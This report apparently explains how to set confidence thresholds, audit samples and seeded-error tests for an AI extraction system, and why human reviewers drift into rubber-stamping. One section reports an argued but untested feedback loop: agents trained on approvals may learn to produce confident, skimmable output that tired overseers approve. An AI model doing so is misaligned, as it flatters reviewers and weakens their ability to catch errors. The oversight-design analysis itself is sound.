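If the insurer sets aside 1,000 letters for its test, about 800 will pass and about 14 of those will be wrong. That supports a target of 3% but not 2%. To have an even chance of confirming that a true rate of 1.75% is below 2%, the insurer would need to check about 8,500 passed letters, which is more than a month's worth. A team with fewer labels should choose a threshold that beats the target by a clear margin in the first half.

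A team with too few labeled letters to split into separate sets can choose and test a threshold on the same letters if it corrects for the number of thresholds it considered. Shen divides the 5% chance of passing an unsafe threshold by that number. With 20 candidates, each is allowed a 0.25% chance, and supporting an error rate of at most 2% takes 297 letters without an error instead of 149. Kotte avoids the correction by starting at the strictest threshold and lowering it step by step until the bound on the error rate first exceeds the target. This procedure can go wrong only if the first unsafe threshold passes by luck.

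These bounds are strict. Shen had 200 labelled questions for each of 22 combinations of model and task. Three combinations met an error limit of 20%, and none met a limit of 10%, even though one combination had an error rate of only 8.1% on the test questions. At that rate, a model makes about 16 errors in 200 questions, so the upper bound is about 12% before any correction.

### What conformal methods guarantee

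*Conformal risk control* is a method that turns labelled cases into a threshold with a guarantee, whatever the model or score. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as controlling the expected value of a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. For the insurer, the loss could be 1 if a letter passes with an error and 0 otherwise. With n labelled letters, the insurer uses the lowest threshold for which

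(passed errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the next letter being wrong. With 1,000 labelled letters and α = 1.5%, the insurer can lower the threshold until it lets through 14 errors.

The guarantee is that a new letter has at most a 1.5% chance, on average, of passing with an error. This is a share of all letters, so it corresponds to the insurer's 140 errors in 10,000, not to its passed-error rate. The average also covers all the labelled samples the insurer might have drawn, so with the threshold from one sample, the chance can be above 1.5%. A related method, Learn-Then-Test, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test and gives a guarantee that holds for the chosen threshold with, say, 95% confidence.

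The overall error rate can be low even when one group of letters has a high error rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies these methods to the commands that AI agents send to other software, shows that a limit on the overall rate allows a rate up to 1/p times as high in a group that makes up a share p of the cases. If a tenth of the insurer's letters are handwritten, 15% of those could pass with errors without breaking an overall limit of 1.5%, provided no other letters passed with errors. A separate threshold for handwritten letters would fix this, but setting it requires a labelled set of handwritten letters.

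All of these guarantees assume that new letters come from the same mix as the labelled sample. When that assumption fails, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that the limit rises by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If a tenth of next month's letters are of a kind missing from the labelled sample, the 1.5% limit could rise to 11.5%, because every letter of that kind might pass with an error. Labelling a fresh sample from the new mix can restore the limit.

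The failures are easy to produce in experiments. Shen applied thresholds chosen on science questions to questions about common misconceptions, and all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In Kotte's tests of six open models, certified thresholds worked well on new cases from the same dataset but missed their target in 14 of 16 runs when moved to a different dataset. Those runs were a hard test, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases and the target was 10%. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome missed just as often, although it worked much better when the inputs changed gradually.

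### Qualifying an agent for clinical audits

In READY, a framework from Scale AI, Chatrath and colleagues apply the procedure of choosing, freezing and testing. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Each agent answered a question about a patient's record with "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375.

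They define the reliability of the whole system as

reliability = coverage × accuracy of the accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of the reviewers

For each agent, they used the first half to find the threshold that needed the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the second half. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target.

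In the first half, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases without review and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the cases in the second half (147 reviews), and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% (111 reviews). Sonnet 5 needed fewer because its stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

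Instead of having clinicians review cases, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly, and repeated the analysis with other accuracy rates.

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

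The gap between the two agents is 27 points if reviewers succeed 80% of the time and less than 2 points if they are perfect. Assuming 90% is also fairly optimistic. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right on a little over half of the cases it escalated, so to reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about three-quarters of its errors without spoiling any correct answers. At the insurer's catch rate of 60%, they would succeed about 82% of the time. The analysis also assumes that reviewers' success rate stays the same whichever cases the threshold selects, although the researchers acknowledge that escalated cases may be harder.

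The other agents show how the procedure can fail. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, so the only threshold that met the target in the first half sent every case to a person. Across all the agents and 31 reliability targets, 46% of the thresholds qualified without the five-point margin and 95% with it. Luck in choosing the threshold explains only part of this difference. The lower bound is also always below the estimate, so a threshold that only just meets the target will usually fail.

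A simpler rule did about as well. When the researchers sent every "indeterminate" answer to review and used confidence only for the rest, an average of 48.9% of cases went to review, compared with 53.0% when they used confidence alone. Indeterminate answers were right only about half the time in these data, which might not hold elsewhere.

All the authors are affiliated with Scale AI, which sells data labelling and AI evaluation services and stands to gain if companies adopt this kind of testing. The method doesn't depend on that commercial interest, and the paper reports several results that don't favour its approach. But the percentages come from one benchmark and from assumptions about reviewers. A reliability of 76% would also be far too low for the insurer.

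### Errors that score above the threshold

Each month, 140 of the insurer's 400 errors are in letters that score above the threshold, so a low-confidence trigger will never reveal them. Suppose a garage changes its invoice and the model starts reading the deposit as the total, with a score of 0.99 every time. The wrong amounts go straight to the payment system, and the review records stay the same.

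The review records can make the threshold look better than it is. Clerks only open letters with low scores, so every error they find is in a low-scoring letter, and the records seem to confirm that errors and low scores go together.

Other conclusions from these records are biased too. The letters under review have an error rate of 13%, compared with 4% for all letters, but the recorded rate is 7.8% because clerks miss some errors. If the insurer used these labels to recalibrate its score, it would have no data above 0.967, the threshold above which nobody reads the letters. If it used them to compare two models, it would miss any new errors the second model makes on letters that look easy.

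Labels from passed outputs alone are not enough either. Kotte proves that a system that learns the outcomes only of outputs it has passed cannot guarantee an error limit under every possible change in the inputs, unless it passes nothing. The insurer therefore needs reliable labels from both sides of the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review a fraction of high-confidence answers to detect changes and retrain the score, but they don't say what fraction.

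### Designing the audit sample

An *audit sample* is a random sample of outputs that passed without review, which people check afterwards to estimate the passed-error rate. If the insurer draws 300 of its 8,000 passed letters each month, the sample should contain about five errors on average (300 × 1.75% = 5.25), but the count will usually vary between 1 and 10 by chance.

Five errors in a sample of 300 letters give an estimated error rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.9%. One month's sample is too small to show whether the rate is 1.5% or 2%. Six months of samples total 1,800 letters, which reduces the margin of error to about 0.6 percentage points either way, provided nothing important changes over that time.

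A single month's sample can still reveal a large problem. Suppose the insurer investigates whenever the sample contains 10 or more errors. If the error rate stays at 1.75%, this rule causes a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate doubles, the insurer has about a 60% chance of noticing in the first month and an 84% chance of noticing within two.

The auditors should type the fields without seeing the model's values or scores, as in the original labelling. If they only check the model's output and catch 60% of errors, as the clerks do, they will find three of the five errors and report an error rate of 1%. At $8 for each careful reading, the sample would cost $2,400 a month, about a tenth of what the uncertainty rule saves.

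A simple random sample may include few letters with the highest scores, where an unexpected error matters most for trust in the score. The insurer can instead draw a fixed number of letters from each score band. Because the bands contain different numbers of letters, it then has to reweight the results by multiplying each band's sample error rate by the number of letters in that band. The sum across bands estimates the total number of letters with errors.

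| Score band | Letters that passed | Letters audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.967 to 0.98 | 3,500 | 100 | 3 | 105 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.99 and above | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 8,000 | 300 | 5 | 150 |

The estimated rate is 150/8,000, or 1.9%. Without reweighting, it would be 5/300, or 1.7%. That is too low because the lowest band has the most errors and the audit sampled a smaller share of its letters. The distortion grows as the sampling becomes more uneven.

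Sampling equally from each band gives a slightly less precise overall estimate than a simple random sample, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points instead of 1.5, but it lets the insurer check each band separately. These checks are weak at first. Zero errors in 100 letters would only support an error rate below 3%, so it takes several months of samples to show whether letters scored above 0.99 are that reliable. The insurer can also sample by stakes, auditing a larger share of the big payments and reweighting them in the same way.

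### When to test again

A test result applies to the system and the letters that produced it. The insurer should label a new sample and repeat the test after any of these events:

- a new model, or a new version of the same one
- a change to the prompt, the list of fields or the way the score is computed
- a new type of document, such as a redesigned claim form or photographs in place of scans
- a change in the mix of letters, for example after a storm or the launch of a new kind of policy
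- an unexplained shift in the scores, or an audit sample with 10 or more errors

Other changes don't need new labels. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, if only the target or the cost of a review changes, an organisation can recompute the threshold from its existing records. If the definition of an error changes, it can often re-score saved outputs.

Some of this monitoring can run automatically. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking drift over a rolling window of recent cases and choosing the threshold again once the drift passes a preset limit. The calculation takes little compute because it involves no training, but it still requires current labels.

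The insurer shouldn't apply the old threshold to a new type of document while it collects those labels. Even a good score may automate far fewer cases on unfamiliar material, as the trained head did. Until the new type has passed its own test, a clerk should process every letter of that type, typing the fields before seeing the model's values. This protects claimants and gives the insurer labels for letters with both high and low scores.

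## How human review turns into rubber-stamping

The audit sample covers the letters that pass. For the others, the insurer relies on its clerks, who catch 60% of the errors in the letters they review. The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate, but the real rate can fall a long way before anyone notices. *Rubber-stamping* means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection. It leaves much the same records as careful review, because most outputs are approved either way.

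*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers' catch rate fell from 93% when half the images contained a target to 70% when only 1% did.

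Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and explain it in different ways. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people can get used to answering "nothing there" and give that answer before they have found the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the effect mainly to drifting attention.

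Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. Their targets are much rarer than the insurer's errors. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. That change also produced more false alarms. Other experiments have reduced the effect by offering rewards or raising people's motivation.

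Finding a weapon in an image is different from comparing a policy number with a letter, so these percentages don't carry over to the insurer. But clerks probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. This gives the uncertainty rule another advantage, because 13% of the lowest-scoring letters that clerks read contain an error, compared with 4% of letters drawn at random. A better model has the opposite effect because it makes errors rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that output can become more expensive to verify as it becomes more accurate, because inspectors miss a larger share of the few errors left.

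Rare errors also weaken the incentive to look. Suppose that checking a letter properly costs a clerk effort worth $1, and the insurer pays a bonus B for each error caught. Careful checking is then worth the clerk's effort only if

(1 − p)dB > 1

where 1 − p is the chance of an error and d the catch rate. With a 13% chance of error and a 60% catch rate, the bonus has to exceed about $13. With a 1% chance, it has to exceed $167. Bastani and Cachon analyse this problem in general, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion that more reliable AI makes vigilance more expensive to motivate. This is a theoretical result about pay, and some reviewers are careful for other reasons.

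### Suggestions that anchor the reviewer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. One cause is anchoring, in which a reviewer who has seen an answer starts from it and looks for reasons to agree.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories for breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

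| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop from their accuracy with correct suggestions may overstate the harm, since the correct suggestions could have helped them do better than they would have alone. The suggestions were also wrong more often than a good product's would be.

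Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

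Checking a draft is closer to the clerks' work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Seeing the outcomes doesn't always correct the bias. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians could see that patients recovered at the same rate whatever their classification, but most still judged the treatment more effective for the "sensitive" ones, even when it did nothing for anyone.

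### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. This is a type of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think a case through instead of accepting a suggestion.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants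 saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, when guessing would have caught 50%. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer caught 52% of the errors, and those who saw its answer first caught 65%. Based on the spread of individual results, this 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, and there was no sign that it helped.

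When the AI was unreliable, the participants who decided first gave final answers that were worse than their initial ones, so they must have abandoned some correct answers. Their initial accuracy showed no significant decline over the four blocks, but their confidence in their initial answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it.

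Participants also rejected good advice, so too much trust can't be the whole explanation. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI, which means they overruled at least one in ten of its correct answers. They had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so a general warning to be more sceptical might only have led them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

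Earlier work was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply showing people an explanation. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first.

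These results don't necessarily conflict. The 2021 study compared forcing with explanations, while the heart-sound trial compared two orders of events. The trial's participants also had to judge a difficult sound, knew little about the patient beyond age group and sex, and had been told the AI was 96% accurate. A first opinion is easier to defend when the reviewer can check it. For example, a clerk who types $1,200 and then sees that the model read $7,200 can look at the page again.

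The trial was also artificial. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, whereas failures in real use are often subtler and reviewers are busier. In the last block, the sound and its visual display didn't match, which may have affected the results.

Even if deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't improve the final answer, it creates a useful record. In the last block, more than half of the initial answers must have contradicted the AI. A hospital that automatically compared initial answers with the AI's could have spotted the failure, even though most participants didn't.

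### Approval by habit and by quota

A reviewer can also stop examining outputs. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people rely on quick, automatic judgement when decisions are routine, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. The paper describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who approve one request after another to keep the work moving. The insurer's clerks correct about one letter in 13 and approve the rest. If approving takes one click and correcting means filling in a form, the software reinforces the habit of approving.

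Quotas can also lead to rubber-stamping, even if reviewers want to be careful. Citing internal documents and former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum alleged in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

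The system, called PXDX, was a rules-based program that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. It checked each claim against Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for each diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

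Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures. A former executive who helped build the system said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

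If the figures are right, the doctors had too many claims to examine them properly. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. The reporting doesn't establish how many of the denials were wrong. One patient, a physician, contested the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so the doctors who signed the denials were unlikely to learn of most of their mistakes.

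### Reviewers who can't object, and skills that fade

Even reviewers with enough time need something to check the output against. The former employees said that Cigna's doctors didn't see patient records. Similarly, a clerk who sees the extracted fields but not the letter can only tell whether the values look plausible, and a misread amount of $7,200 looks as plausible as the correct $1,200.

Reviewers may also have evidence but risk more by objecting than by agreeing. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose malpractice suits. The finding comes from mock juries (Das, *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*), so it may not predict real verdicts. But a doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling the AI has a reason to approve. A clerk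 has a similar reason if every held payment counts against a processing target and nobody traces missed errors to the approver.

Reviewers lose their skill more slowly. In 1983 Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a machine does more of the work, yet still have to take over when it fails. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented endoscopists becoming less proficient after using AI during colonoscopies. At the insurer, clerks who once typed every letter know which claim forms put the deposit above the total, but their successors may never have learned this.

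People can keep a skill by using it. *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026) suggests that doctors compare an AI's interpretation of heart and lung sounds with what they hear themselves. Deciding before seeing the AI's output might therefore help preserve skill, even if it does little for the case at hand. The heart-sound trial was too short to test this.

### How an unchanged rule decays

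These causes can combine to ruin a rule that once worked. Suppose the insurer's rule is to review the lowest-scoring fifth of its letters. Over two years, the number of letters doubles to 20,000 a month and a better model cuts the error rate from 4% to 1%, but nobody changes the rule. The lowest-scoring fifth still contains 65% of the errors. The insurer keeps the same review staff, at a cost of $8,000 a month, so they have three minutes per letter instead of six. In the last column, we assume that less time and rarer errors reduce the catch rate from 60% to 20%.

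| Per month | At the start | Two years later, catch rate unchanged | Two years later, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Letters reviewed | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors among them | 260 (13%) | 130 (3.25%) | 130 (3.25%) |
| Errors caught | 156 | 78 | 26 |
| Net gain from review | $23,200 | $7,600 | −$2,800 |
| Errors that take effect, per 10,000 letters | 244 | 61 | 87 |

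The review now loses money. More than half of the drop in its value is welcome, because it comes from having fewer errors to catch. The other $10,400 a month comes from clerks catching a smaller share of the errors. The insurer could easily overlook this loss, because fewer errors reach claimants than before and complaints probably go down. Clerks also now find errors in only 0.65% of the letters they read. A manager could take this as evidence of an excellent model, although the true error rate in those letters is five times as high.

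The clerks used to find an error after about 77 minutes of reading, but now it takes them nearly eight hours, or about one working day.

A rule that sends letters to review when a calibrated score is below a fixed threshold of 0.967 would partly adjust as the model improves, because fewer letters would score that low. A rule that sends a fixed share of letters to review, or requires a person to approve every case, doesn't adjust.

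### Whether agents degrade their own oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and deploy AI agents makes this decay worse. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. The person overseeing it is often also its user, who has to approve the steps but wants the task finished. They also argue that because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, which leaves the user least able to intervene when something unusual goes wrong.

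They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Problems would then be even harder for future overseers to notice.

The paper argues a position and doesn't report an experiment. Its account of overload and habit fits the evidence above. The evidence for lasting damage is less direct, because much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who checked an AI's work. These roles overlap when a user oversees an agent, but not when a clerk compares fields with a letter all day. The feedback loop is plausible, since training on human ratings can already make models too agreeable, but the paper doesn't show that worn-out overseers have caused it.

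People can also review well under better conditions. The very experienced readers of brain scans weren't swayed by false findings. The radiologists mentioned earlier were usually right when they overruled an AI. In the search experiments, showing people frequent targets with feedback improved their detection. These reviewers had expertise, evidence they could examine for themselves, or prompt feedback. None of these studies followed reviewers for years, so they can't rule out a slow decline in review quality. They suggest that quality depends more on how an organisation sets up the work than on the mere fact of overseeing a machine.

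This fits Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations, though it weakens their slogan. They want developers to group related actions into one review instead of interrupting the user at every step, and to let software check whatever needs no judgement. They want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward volume. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view first, which did not help in the heart-sound trial. Scheduled breaks and rotation have the advantage of not depending on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

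Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Only studies that follow reviewers over months or years could settle the question.

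Mitchell and colleagues say better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can anchor the reviewer's judgment. A better screen also can't restore the three minutes per letter that the insurer's clerks lost when volume doubled.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated AI so well aligned that it makes oversight unnecessary, though some people expect it. They add that training on user preferences can't be relied on to produce such AI, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful. They would let developers train on reviewers' approvals only after checking those approvals against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing. For example, a developer could plant known errors in an agent's plans and give less weight to approvals from people who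 missed them.

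## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Organisations usually track how often reviewers approve, how long they take and how often they overrule the system. These figures are very easy to collect, but none of them measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which could fall from 60% to 20% without a noticeable change in any of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent that officially needs a person's approval is in practice acting alone.

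### Approval rates

Suppose reviewers approve 97% of the outputs in their queue and reject 3%. If 13% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewers have rejected at most 3/13 of the errors, or 23%, even if every rejection was right. If only 1% are wrong, the same 3% is enough to reject every error and a few correct outputs too. In general,

catch rate ≤ rejection rate / error rate

A 97% approval rate in the insurer's queue of 2,000 letters means reviewers rejected 60. Those rejections could include every error if there were 20, but not if there were 260. Reviewers could also have rejected only correct letters, so the approval rate doesn't rule out a catch rate of zero in either case.

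The error rate has to be measured independently of the review. If an insurer used the 7.8% from its clerks' records, it would be dividing the rejection rate by itself. The result would always be 100%, so the insurer would always conclude that its clerks might be catching every error.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing, but this inference is sound only if the operator has seen enough outputs. At an error rate of 1%, 50 outputs in a row contain no errors about 60% of the time, so even a perfect reviewer would often reject nothing. In the insurer's queue, where errors are more common, a clerk who catches 60% of them has less than a 2% chance of approving 50 letters in a row.

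### Review time and overrides

Review time can show that someone didn't review an output properly, but not that they did. A clerk who approves a nine-page letter in 20 seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes six minutes may have been on the phone instead of reading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the output doesn't belong in a review queue.

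Whether review time varies with the case is more informative. Mitchell and colleagues list two warning signs: review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or it doesn't rise when the work gets more complex. The first could mean only that clerks have had more practice or a better screen. The second is stronger evidence of careless review. A nine-page letter should take about twice as long as an average one, so a clerk who spends the same time on both is probably skimming.

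Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The insurer can record whether a clerk opened the claim file before approving an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2026, because a clerk who didn't open the file hasn't checked the date, however long the approval took.

A fall in the override rate over several months may mean that the model has improved or that clerks have stopped disagreeing with it. Comparing override rates in the first and last hours of a shift can distinguish between these explanations if letters arrive in random order, because the model is the same all day. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good, since reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. The ICO expects organisations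 to log overrides and the reasons for them, which makes this possible.

Override accuracy is the share of overrides that were right. It shows whether reviewers override good outputs, but it doesn't count the errors they approved. In this invented comparison, four clerks each review 500 letters, 65 of which are wrong.

| Clerk | Overrides | Approval rate | Overrides that were right | Catch rate | Correct letters spoiled |
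|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 92.2% | 39 (100%) | 60% | 0 |
| B | 15 | 97.0% | 15 (100%) | 23% | 0 |
| C | 39 | 92.2% | 5 (13%) | 8% | 34 |
| D | 65 | 87.0% | 39 (60%) | 60% | 26 |

Clerk B never overrides wrongly but misses 50 errors. Clerk C overrides letters at random and has the same approval rate as clerk A. Clerk D catches as many errors as A but undoes two-thirds of the benefit by spoiling correct letters. The figures are linked:

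catch rate = override rate × accuracy of overrides / error rate

An insurer that checks its overrides knows the first two terms, but it still needs either the error rate or a direct measurement of the catch rate.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is an output known to be wrong that someone places in the review queue. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of their overall catch rate.

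Airports have tested screeners for years with *threat image projection*, or TIP. The X-ray software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, and the screener has to spot it. Rules from the European Commission (2015) forbid any hint before the screener responds. Afterwards, the software shows the screener whether they caught the projected threat, missed it or raised an alarm when none was projected. Operators must be able to adjust the share of bags with a projected threat and store each screener's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

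Managers at each US airport check the results every month, and screeners who score below a target get remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also uses the results to maintain its images. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots, and re-examine one that many people miss in case it is unrealistically hard.

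The insurer could add 50 seeds a month to its 2,000 letters. The best seeds are copies of letters that the model actually misread, which the insurer can take from the audit sample. It can also take a letter with known data and change one field, as long as the change resembles a real mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with company accounts, using errors such as transposed digits, a figure from the wrong period and a figure from another company. The insurer's equivalents might be a deposit in place of the total, or the date of the letter in place of the accident date.

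Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be missing values. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may find different errors hard to catch, but a test that only changes values can't show whether human reviewers notice missing ones.

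Seeded letters that clerks miss must never reach the payment system. The insurer should keep a list of all seeded letters, hide it from clerks, have software block every letter on it from payment, and check each day that the number removed matches the number placed. The real letter goes through separately, so no claimant waits for a test to finish. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes the same safeguard for agents, in which the reviewer sees a harmless but materially incorrect proposal and software stops it before it takes effect.

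Clerks should know that the queue contains seeds, roughly how many, and how the results will be used, but not which letters are seeds. Someone outside the team should place the seeds. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the same kind of test. The TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

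### How much 50 seeds can show

If clerks catch 30 of the 50 seeds, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. This is the *Wilson interval*. With p as the share caught, n as the number of seeds and z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This wide range has little effect on the insurer's threshold, which would be 0.957 at a catch rate of 46% and 0.972 at 72%. It matters more for spotting a decline. If clerks caught only 10 of the next 50 seeds, the interval would be 11% to 33%, clearly below the first one. A drop to 20 of 50 would be borderline, and the insurer should wait for another month's results before acting.

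One month of results also gives little information about any one clerk. If four clerks share the queue, each sees 12 or 13 seeds, and catching 8 of 13 is consistent with a catch rate from 36% to 82%. The insurer needs about four months of results to judge a clerk as precisely as it judges the whole team in one month.

These seeds test only the clerks. To test the score as well, the insurer can add a letter that the model is known to misread to the incoming mail and see whether anything stops it. The clerks catch 60% of the errors they see, but the whole process catches only 156 of the insurer's 400 errors, or 39%. Testing the whole process matters most where automated filters decide nearly everything that people see. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and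 that people review about 50 of them. Testing only those reviewers would not reveal any failure of the monitors.

### Objections to seeding

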